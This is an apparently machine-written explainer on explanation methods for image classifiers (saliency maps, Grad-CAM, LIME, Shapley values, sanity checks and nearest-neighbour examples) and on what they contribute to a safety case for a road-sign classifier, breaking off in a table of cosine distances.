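# Explaining image classifications by salient features or by similar examples, and what each offers a safety case

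## Two ways to explain a classification, and what a safety case asks of them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Some classifiers identify road signs for cars, and others sort chest X-rays by likely disease. Nearly all are neural networks, programs with millions of numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. Engineers do not specify how the network should tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, and nobody can simply read the criterion off the parameters after training. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore built methods that attach an explanation to the network's output.

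Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a junction "stop sign". One method explains the label by marking a red octagon in the photograph. This is an *explanation by reason*, which cites features of the image as grounds for the classification. Another method explains it by showing three training images. This is an *explanation by analogy*, which shows training images, or parts of them, that the classifier treats as similar to the new image. Engineers who have to argue that a car can safely act on the label need to know how strong each explanation is as evidence, and that depends partly on how the network arrives at a label.

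### From pixels to a label

The network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list x of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. Units in the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers respond to larger patterns such as a corner or a letter. The last layer before the decision produces the *embedding*, h(x), a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The rest of the computation uses only the embedding, so two images with nearly equal embeddings give it nearly the same input, however different they look to a person.

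From the embedding the network computes one score per class. For class k it holds a list of weights wₖ, as long as the embedding, and a constant bₖ. The score is

sₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

where the dot means that the network multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(sₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x))

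The sum runs over all the classes. With scores of 3 for "stop", 1 for "give way" and 0 for "speed limit", the formula gives about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the label is "stop". Most methods of explanation by reason work back from a class score to x, while methods of explanation by analogy usually compare h(x) with the embeddings of the training images.

The label leaves out most of what the network computed. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) gives the example of a person walking a bicycle. A classifier might assign 0.55 to "cyclist", 0.40 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car", and so return "cyclist", which is wrong. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often each class is correct, the true class is cyclist or pedestrian 95% of the time, so a car that acts safely towards both acts safely towards the true class at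 least that often. The softmax formula does not guarantee calibration, even though its outputs always look like probabilities.

### Rules, cases and categories

Both kinds of explanation are older than deep learning. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, worked from if-then rules and could print the chain of rules that led to a conclusion. According to Preece (2017), developers used these traces to find faulty rules, while users wanted them as assurance that they could trust the output. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) points out that neural networks, by contrast, are not symbolic, so the activation patterns of their artificial neurons offer no readable trace, and explanations often have to be produced after the fact. The paper gives the example of a set of similar known cases from the training data.

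That idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a system stores past cases with their outcomes, retrieves the ones most like the new case and reuses what happened in them. The system presents the retrieved case as its explanation, much as a judge cites a precedent. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) compares this with the rule-based approach of the time, which trained a readable set of rules or a decision tree to imitate the opaque model. Readable rules tended to imitate the model poorly. In one study the paper cites, the imitation kept just 60% of the improvement gained by combining several models. A past case is a fact, and it takes the same simple form however complicated the model is. Nugent and Cunningham call this "explanation by analogy" and think people relate to it quickly.

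They also saw its weak point, which is that the user has to understand why the old case is relevant to the new one. Much of the knowledge needed to understand this is built into the measure of similarity, where a novice may never notice it. Some feature of the retrieved case may even count against the class it is meant to support. Rissland (2006) similarly complained that few systems could explain a classification by analogy with past examples, and that even fewer could explain their model of similarity and why it suited the problem.

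Nugent and Cunningham's proposed remedy uses an explanation by reason to guide the choice of an explanation by analogy. Their system varies the features of the new case slightly, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients show which features matter near this case, and the system uses them as weights when it searches for similar cases.

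Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, survey systems in which a neural network makes the prediction and a case-based system, running on the same data, explains it. They identified only 21 distinct systems of this kind among 1,102 search results, and trace the approach to a group at a Korean technical university in 1999. Separating prediction from explanation weakens one argument for explaining by cases, which is that a true case-based system decides by its cases, so showing them shows how it decided. A network does not decide that way, so the retrieved cases explain its output only as far as the retrieval reflects what the network computed. Keane and Kenny accordingly list the fidelity of the extracted feature weights among the conditions for success.

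Psychologists have had a parallel argument about how people classify things, which Salay and Czarnecki review. On the classical theory, a concept consists of necessary and sufficient conditions for membership. Wittgenstein attacked this view by looking for conditions that all games meet and finding none. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that categories are graded, with some members more typical than others. She proposed that people judge membership by similarity to a *prototype*, a central case that has most of the common features. Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people instead compare a new object with many remembered examples, or *exemplars*. The accepted view now is that people use some combination of these.

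Machine learning has borrowed these terms and changed their meaning. An exemplar is now a whole training image shown because it resembles the new one, and a prototype is a part of a training image that a network has learned to compare new images with. The terms and the psychology behind them don't guarantee that a network groups images as people do. Salay and Czarnecki hope that such a match could count as evidence for safety, but they concede that the argument depends on the network's measure of similarity agreeing with human judgement, and the studies they found on this had mixed results.

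Surveys of explainable AI mostly use another pair of terms. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) divides the methods for complex models into feature-importance and example-based ones. For images, explanations by reason are largely feature-importance methods, usually *saliency maps*, which are heatmaps that score each region of an image by its contribution to the classifier's output. The example-based group is broader than explanation by analogy, since it includes counterfactuals (similar inputs that receive a different output), adversarial examples (inputs with a small deliberate change that causes an error) and influential instances (the training items that most affected the model's parameters). A training image that strongly affected the parameters is not necessarily one that the trained classifier treats as similar to the image being explained.

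Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) put the contrast in a neat arithmetical form. Feature attribution gives each feature a value φ so that the values add up to the prediction:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = prediction

Example attribution gives each training example a weight a so that the weights, multiplied by the examples' labels y, add up to the same prediction:

a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₘyₘ = prediction

If three training images carry a weight of one third each, and all three have the label 1 for "stop", the prediction is 1. If one of them is replaced by a give-way sign with the label 0, the prediction falls to two thirds. The same output can therefore have a complete explanation in terms of the picture and another in terms of the training data. Dong and colleagues expect the explanation by examples to help most where the features are hard to interpret, which is surely the case for single pixels.

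*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) uses "analogy" more narrowly, only for relations among four objects of the form "a is to b as c is to d", and proposes explanations based on these relations as a complement to explanations by similarity. Under this definition, the three stop signs are a similarity-based explanation.

### Faithful, convincing, correct

People often confuse three questions when they judge an explanation: whether it faithfully describes what produced the classifier's output, whether it convinces the person who sees it, and whether the classifier's decision is correct. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, separates the first two in its principles for explainable AI. An explanation should be understandable to its users and, as a separate requirement, should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. Another principle is that the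 system itself should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident.

Researchers call an explanation's power to convince people its "plausibility", as distinct from its faithfulness to the model. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) illustrates the difference with a cat detector whose explanation mentions whiskers and a tail, while the prediction may rest on unrelated texture patterns. People will accept whiskers as a reason for "cat" whatever the network did, so their acceptance doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. A test of faithfulness must be one that the explanation can fail. One such test randomises the network's parameters and runs the explanation method again. Summarising the lesson of earlier work on saliency maps, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that an explanation that stays the same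 after this change fails to explain anything about the model. The same paper treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, following Jacovi and Goldberg, who separated it from plausibility in 2020.

A faulty sign classifier shows how all three answers can differ. Suppose almost every stop sign in its training data stands beside a white line painted across the road, and the network has learned to rely on the line. The line is then a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but does not define the class.

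- A give-way sign stands beside such a line. The classifier returns "stop", and a saliency map marks the line. The explanation is faithful, but it convinces nobody, and the decision is wrong.
- A red octagonal shop board hangs beside such a line. The classifier returns "stop", and a poor explanation method marks the board. A hurried viewer is convinced, although the line produced the output and there is no road sign in the picture.
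- A real stop sign stands beside its line. The classifier returns "stop", which is correct, and a defective method marks a patch of sky. That is neither faithful nor convincing.

Explanation by analogy makes this fault harder to see. For the real stop sign, the classifier's nearest training images would be other stop signs with white lines. The classifier does treat these images as similar, and the viewer finds them convincing, but the viewer will almost certainly assume that the classifier relied on the octagonal shape rather than the white lines.

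Philosophers distinguish samples from exemplars, building on Catherine Elgin's theory of how examples work. Any example has countless features but is meant to convey only a few of them. A *sample* leaves the viewer to work out which ones, like a snapshot of an untypical robin among several other birds. An *exemplar* is chosen or designed to prevent misreading, like the drawing of a robin in a field guide, which emphasises the red breast and leaves out the clutter. The difference is one of degree. Most of the training images that machine-learning researchers call exemplars are samples by this standard, because a watermark or a background may be the feature that counts. Saliency maps do somewhat better, since they point to a place in the image, but they don't show which feature of that place mattered. A mark on the octagon could refer to its colour, its shape or its lettering.

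Experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) suggest that nobody should count on better training to make the three answers agree again. The paper examines explanation-guided learning, in which developers use explanations during training to steer an image classifier towards the evidence they intend it to use. Some training objectives made the explanations more plausible and also raised their measured fidelity, though less consistently. Another objective, Sufficiency, could make the classifiers more robust when the shortcut changed and draw them towards the foreground of the image, but the fidelity score of their explanations fell. High fidelity indicated that an explanation captured the model's current decision process, but that process could still rely on the wrong evidence.

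Faithfulness can also be hard to guarantee in principle. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) notes that even methods that use information from inside a network may not report the operation that generated the decision. Even a perfectly faithful explanation by reason only describes which features influenced the output. McDermid and colleagues stress that XAI methods do not supply reasons that justify a decision to the people it affects. Those reasons have to come from the humans who chose the data and the design.

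### A small claim about a sign classifier

In a *safety case*, a developer argues from evidence that using a system for a particular purpose, in particular surroundings, carries an acceptably low risk. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where companies used to show safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on whether following rules made anyone examine the whole system. In a safety case, the developer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. Critics reply that good safety cases are hard to write and review, so a weak one can create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

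Such an argument is difficult to make for perception. Engineers use machine learning for tasks like image classification because the tasks are difficult to specify, as *The missing link* (2021) observes in a discussion of automated driving, and machine learning then adds its own obstacles to assurance.

The parts of a safety case are easiest to see on a small scale. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. In the definition that *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) reports, it limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty about that value. For the sign classifier it might read: "In daylight, in this city, the classifier misses at most one in 10,000 of the stop signs that the car approaches, and we hold this with 95% confidence." The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller ones, until each is small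 enough for a piece of *evidence*, such as a test report, to support it directly. Here there could be three:

- In a test on photographs from the city, the miss rate stayed below the limit.
- The photographs are representative of the signs and conditions that cars will meet.
- The classifier recognises stop signs by the signs themselves, and not by things that happen to stand near them.

These statements depend on an assumption, for instance that the camera is clean and working. Test results support the statement about the miss rate, and a survey of the city's roads could support the one about the photographs. Explanations most obviously support the statement about how the classifier recognises signs, but only if they are faithful to the classifier. A saliency map that marks octagons because people like to see them marked is no evidence for that statement. The test checks whether individual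 decisions are correct, and the classifier with the white-line shortcut might pass it comfortably if every stop sign in the city has its white line.

The same paper defines *assurance* as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds. *Trust* is the attitude of the people who use the system, and *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes it as established once nobody needs to validate the system's decisions any more. Drivers can come to trust a system without such grounds, and McDermid and colleagues warn that explanations contribute to unjustified trust when they look more rigorous and complete than they are.

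*Safety integrity*, finally, is the likelihood that a safety function works when it is needed, and engineers usually state it as a limit on the failure rate. Here the function is to recognise a stop sign in time to brake, and the limit is one miss in 10,000. Many industries sort such limits into safety integrity levels, and *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) notes that engineers commonly use these levels to set how rigorous the assurance must be. The limit covers every stop sign the car will ever approach in the city, but an explanation of the photograph at the junction concerns only one decision.

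## Explanations from salient features

An explanation from salient features, for the photograph at the junction, is usually a saliency map, which can be made in two main ways. Gradient methods trace the score for "stop" back through the network to the pixels. Perturbation methods cover parts of the photograph and record how the output changes, without looking inside the network. The two kinds of heatmap can look similar, but their values measure different things.

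### Tracing the score back to the pixels

The simplest gradient method, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for image classifiers, gives each pixel value xᵢ the derivative of the class score:

Gᵢ(x) = ∂sₖ(x) / ∂xᵢ

If the derivative at a pixel is 5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.05. The map usually shows the size of each derivative but not its sign.

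A derivative measures sensitivity to tiny changes, so it can miss how much a feature contributes to the score. Suppose the score for "stop" equals the sign's redness r until r reaches 1, then stays at 1 for any redder sign. At r = 2 the derivative is zero, so the map leaves the sign blank, even though removing all the red would lower the score from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

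Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation by collecting derivatives along a path. The user picks a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any feature, typically a black image. A computer then fades from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line and averages the derivative along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂sₖ(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

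In the example, with a baseline of r = 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole score. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the values always sum to the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline, provided the score is differentiable. In practice a sum replaces the integral, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral's true value.

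*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice of baseline an open research question. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the photograph gets a value of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel. The paper also acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

### A class activation map worked by hand

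Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy, so many developers stop the calculation earlier, at the last layer that preserves position. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, each filter in that layer produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses networks that average each feature map into one number and compute the class scores directly from the list of averages, which is the embedding.

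Take a tiny network with two filters and feature maps of two by two cells:

A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A² = [[0, 0], [2, 2]]

Each map averages to 1. If the weights for "stop" are 3 and 1, and the constant is zero, the score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. To get the class activation map, one applies the weights to the feature maps before averaging:

M = 3A¹ + 1A² = [[12, 0], [2, 2]]

The mean of the four cells is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, which equals the class score because weighting and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then weighting. For a network of this kind, the map only breaks the score down by cell. It is faithful in the narrow sense that it involves no approximation, but it adds no evidence about whether the score is right.

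The rearrangement also discards information about which feature contributed to each cell. Suppose the first filter responds to red paint and the second to white lettering, and that in another photograph the first feature map is all zeros and the second is [[12, 0], [2, 2]]. The score is 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 and the map is [[12, 0], [2, 2]], both the same as before. The top-left cell has a high value because of red paint in the first photograph and lettering in the second. The map shows only where the evidence is, and only approximately, because each filter responds to a patch of the image that may be larger than the cell.

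Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from standard networks and retrain them, which usually cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by replacing the weights with averaged derivatives. For class k and feature map Aᵐ with Z cells, they compute

αₘ = (1/Z) Σ ∂sₖ / ∂Aᵐᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the cells, and the heatmap is

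L = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the tiny network, every cell of A¹ has the derivative ¾ and every cell of A² has ¼, so Grad-CAM gives [[3, 0], [0.5, 0.5]], the same picture with every value a quarter as large. In the many networks that have further layers between the feature maps and the score, the derivatives give only a linear approximation to what those layers do, and the cells no longer have to add up to any particular value. The ReLU also removes all evidence against the class from the picture.

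Selvaraju and colleagues found that their coarse heatmap clearly located a cat in a photograph but did not make clear why the network had chosen "tiger cat". They therefore multiplied it by a heatmap from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, showed stripes and pointed ears in fine detail.

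### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods need only the classifier's output. The oldest, occlusion, appeared in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It covers one part of the image, runs the classifier again, and measures that part's importance by how much the output falls.

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), covers many parts at once and fits a simple model to the results.

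1. An algorithm divides the photograph into *superpixels*, irregular patches of similar pixels.
2. The program greys out a random set of superpixels, records which ones are still visible as a list z of ones and zeros, and runs the classifier on the altered photograph. It repeats this many times.
3. It fits a linear model, g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …, to the classifier's outputs, and gives more weight to altered photographs that are close to the original. The coefficients β become the heatmap.

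By default, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses 50 superpixels and samples 1,000 of about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. The paper proposes filling the grey holes in photographs with plausible synthetic content, because photographs with holes are unrealistic and the classifier may respond to the holes.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that the regression is fitted to the ones and zeros, not to the image. The fitted model therefore contains no information about the colour, shape or lettering inside a superpixel, and its coefficient represents the presence of the whole patch. The class activation map has the same limitation. Dividing the image into patches can also introduce error. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) stresses that the explanation depends on the segmentation algorithm. *LIMEcraft*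 (2021) found that noise in the image or a partly hidden object can spoil the division, so it lets users draw the patches by hand.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a photograph, start with every superpixel covered and uncover them one by one in some order. Each superpixel gets credit for the change in output when it appears, and its Shapley value φⱼ is the average credit over all n! possible orders:

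φⱼ = (1/n!) Σ [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

Here T is the set of superpixels already visible when j appears, and v is the classifier's output when only that set is visible. The values add up to the output for the full photograph minus the output for the fully covered one. Fifty superpixels have too many possible orders to run through, so programs approximate the values. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes one approximation, GradientSHAP. It takes gradients at random points between a baseline and the image, multiplies each by the difference between the image and the baseline, and averages the results. This assumes that features are independent and that the network is roughly linear between the baseline and the image.

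All three methods give one number per region, and one number cannot describe how regions work together. Suppose only two superpixels matter in a photograph, the outline of the sign and its lettering. Network A assigns "stop" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Network B assigns 0.9 only if both are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The methods give these values to the outline and the lettering:

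| Method | Network A: either is enough | Network B: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Dirt on the lettering would make network B miss the sign but would not affect network A, yet the two networks have identical LIME and Shapley maps. Their LIME models differ only in the constant β₀, which a heatmap does not show. Occlusion produces different maps for the two networks, but network A's is blank, as if neither region mattered. LIME usually gives more weight to nearly intact photographs, and this weighting would move its coefficients towards the occlusion values. Finding which regions are enough for the decision on their own requires a different kind of explanation.

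Perturbation is also slow, since each map takes many runs of the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM's maps closely resemble occlusion maps but take a small fraction of the computation.

### Maps for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels might become 196 patches, each represented by a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called *attention* computes how much each patch should draw on every other patch and mixes their numbers accordingly.

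Occlusion, LIME, the plain gradient and integrated gradients all work on a vision transformer unchanged. Grad-CAM needs values arranged in a grid, so Cedro and Chlebus follow the common practice of taking the patch values from a normalisation layer in the last block and arranging them in a 14 by 14 grid. By that layer, attention has mixed information between patches several times, so the values at one position may describe content from another.

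Other methods use attention itself. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) describes attention rollout as combining the attention weights of all layers to estimate how information flows from each patch to the output. The attention weights do not depend on the class being explained, so plain rollout gives a single map for all classes.

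Relevance propagation gives a map for each class. It starts from the class score and distributes it backwards layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed, so that the total stays constant. In a transformer, the attention weights and the normalisation both depend on the image, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that this stops the total from staying constant. The usual fix is to freeze both at the values they took for this image. The map then explains the output given the attention weights, but not why the weights took those values. Freezing seems to improve localisation. In the paper's own version of the method for a vision transformer, it gave a localisation score of 0.711, against 0.624 when the full gradient ran through the attention block.

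### Randomising the weights

A heatmap may mark the octagon because the network relied on it, or because the method picks out sharp edges in any photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests to separate these cases. The first is the weight randomisation already mentioned. They started at the output layer and worked downwards, making a new map at each stage. For the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A method passes if its maps change substantially. They used a large classifier for ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) and smaller classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing.

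The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even after every layer was randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. The stripes that Guided Grad-CAM draws on the tiger cat are therefore poor evidence that the network used stripes.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The map still showed the outline of the bird in a test photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The new map still correlated with the original when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The likely cause is that the formula multiplies each averaged derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph itself remains visible in the map.

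Work on transformers has since confirmed that the result of the randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer for medical images that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, which suggests a clear failure, but the two shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values score high on cosine similarity almost regardless of content. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a transformer designed to produce patch-level maps, also found more similarity after randomisation with one correlation measure than with another, though it counts the test as passed.

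Cedro and Chlebus reset ten random layers in each of several networks and measured the change in each method's map as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For the smaller of their two transformers, the change ranged from 0.69 with Grad-CAM to 0.93 with GradientSHAP, so every method they tried depended considerably on the weights. They also shuffled the pixels of the input. On both transformers, the distance between Grad-CAM's old and new maps was 0.000 to three decimal places. This could mean that the map hardly depends on how the pixels are arranged, or only that Grad-CAM's raw values are small, so the result is weaker evidence than the correlations.

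Defenders of heatmaps have questioned the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the data. If a photograph has one object in the centre, a method tends to highlight much the same area whatever the network's weights are. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained one network to report the digit and another to report the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed the test. The plain gradient also passed. This shows that Guided Backpropagation is not simply an edge detector. It does not show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs with a single main object, such as a cropped road sign.

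*Playing the Network Backward* compares the whole backward calculation in the trained and randomised networks, and finds clear differences even where the final heatmaps look alike. The calculation did depend on the weights in those cases, but a person who sees only the heatmap cannot benefit from that. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic because randomising from the top down has known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand.

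### Shifting the input

The opposite test changes something that makes no difference to the network and checks that the map stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same digits shifted to values from −1 to 0. They kept the weights the same and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift exactly. Both networks had the same derivatives and gave the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

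The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the original network and its twin, which cancels a uniform shift in the input, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps. If a white pixel has a derivative of 2, its value in the map is 2 × 1 = 2 for the original network and 2 × 0 = 0 for the twin. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was the darkest image in the data, but not when it was all zeros. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a chequered pattern, which the twin again cancelled, and the integrated gradients maps differed with every baseline they tried. By choosing the shift, they could also produce a misleading map of their choice, such as a cat drawn over a digit. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over several noisy copies of an image, gave matching maps only when the underlying method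 did.

One defence of integrated gradients is that its maps ought to differ between the two encodings. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the original encoding and a white one in the shifted encoding, so the maps compare the digit with different images. This defence works only if whoever reads the map knows the baseline and what it means, which the heatmap itself doesn't show.

### Asking about a different class

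A map for "stop" ought to differ from a map for "give way" on the same photograph. Class activation maps can differ in this way. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested how often maps for different classes differ. It sampled 1,000 images for each network and data set, kept those that the network classified correctly, and made one map for the most probable class and another for the runner-up. It then counted how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half, which is a generous limit because two unrelated maps would share only about 5% of those pixels.

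Grad-CAM passed on one of four ImageNet networks, DenseNet, and failed on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt. Of its later variants, Ablation-CAM also passed on one network, LayerCAM on two, and Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on three. The choice of layer also made a large difference. Grad-CAM failed on DenseNet too when Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the network's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer. Their own method, CASE, passed on all four networks. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the part it shares with the three classes the network most often confuses with that class.

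A method can produce more distinct maps without identifying more influential pixels. When Williamson and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels chosen by each method on ResNet, the network's confidence fell by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that was not significant. On VGG, confidence fell by 0.132 for CASE and 0.154 for LayerCAM, even though LayerCAM had failed the overlap test on that network.

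Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, reply in effect that critics fault heatmaps for not answering a question they weren't being used to answer. Asking "Why husky?" is different from asking "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" The answer also depends on which alternative is chosen. Fur texture may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat.

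The tiny network from before supports these points. Let the weights for "give way" be 2 and 1. Its map is then [[8, 0], [2, 2]] and its score is 3. The map for "stop" was [[12, 0], [2, 2]], so both maps peak in the top-left cell, and both are exact. The answer to "Why stop and not give way?" is the difference between them, [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. Its mean of 1 is the gap between the scores, which by the softmax formula makes "stop" about 2.7 times as probable as "give way". The map for "stop" alone does not show why the network preferred it to "give way". Comparing the classes still does not address the effect of the layer, a setting that users seldom see. Grad-CAM passed or failed on the same network and the same pair of classes depending on which layer was used.

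### Whether the map lands on the object

Another common test compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Cedro and Chlebus did this for 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters, including two vision transformers, on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. For an outline containing K pixels, they measured what share of the heatmap's K highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

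Nearly all the networks classified the pet photographs almost perfectly, but the heatmaps were much worse at locating the pet. The best score was 0.458, for Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM scored about 0.31 on both transformers, and integrated gradients scored 0.350 on the smaller one and 0.328 on the larger. The outlines covered 29.7% of the average photograph, so a random map would score about 0.30, and many of these heatmaps were barely better than that.

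Larger networks did not generally produce better maps. In 90 statistical comparisons across network sizes, the largest network in a family came out best in 11, a smaller one did as well or better in 31, and there was no significant difference in 48. Most of the differences were small. A developer therefore has no reason to expect better maps from a larger classifier.

A low localisation score is harder to interpret, because either the map misrepresents the network or the network uses the background. A perfectly faithful map of the classifier with the white-line shortcut would score zero for finding the stop sign. Localisation can test faithfulness only when the evaluator already knows which object the network uses, as with the artificial images in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

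### When methods disagree

Taken together, the results for four common methods on ordinary images do not single out a winner:

| Method | Random weights or labels | Shifted input | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | passes | passes | not in the CASE study |
| Integrated gradients | depends on whether signs count | depends on the baseline | not in the CASE study |
| Guided Backpropagation | fails | passes | not in the CASE study |
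| Grad-CAM | passes | not in the shift study | passes on one network of four |

The methods also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For one retinal scan in *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion methods marked a narrow region at the bottom, while Grad-CAM and the transformer's built-in map spread their scores widely.

Developers often try to settle such disputes with a deletion score. They remove pixels in the order each map ranks them and prefer the map that makes the classifier's output fall fastest. Singh and colleagues list several problems with this method. An image with holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone. Retraining the network on damaged images reduces this problem, but then the score describes a different network. In one of their examples, a tight heatmap and one that covered a lot of irrelevant area both scored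 0.118. The score is also misleading when an image contains several pieces of evidence that are each enough for the classification. Network A above would keep its probability of 0.9 after losing the outline, so a map that correctly marked the outline would look wrong.

There is usually no independent record of the true explanation to compare with, so Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that an explanation deserves trust when different methods arrive at it, much as scientists trust a result that several kinds of instrument confirm. Because methods can all agree and all be wrong, they first require each method to give consistent explanations across related cases. LIME and Shapley values agree exactly on networks A and B, but neither shows that one of those networks would miss a stop sign with dirty lettering.

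## Explanations from similar training images

The usual way to explain the junction photograph's "stop" label by analogy is to search the training set for images whose embeddings are close to the photograph's. This works for any network with an embedding, but the images explain the label only if they influenced the decision.

### Retrieving the nearest images

The search takes four steps.

1. A program runs every training image through the network as far as the embedding, and stores each embedding with the image's label.
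2. When a new image arrives, the program computes its embedding in the same way.
3. It measures the distance from the new embedding to each stored one and ranks the training images from nearest to farthest.
4. It shows the k nearest images, the *nearest neighbours*, usually with their labels.

A common measure is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings u and v:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

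Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The distance is 0 for two embeddings that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, the photograph's embedding is (3, 4), and the training set has four images:

| Training image | Label | Embedding | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | (6, 8) | 0.00 | 5.0 |
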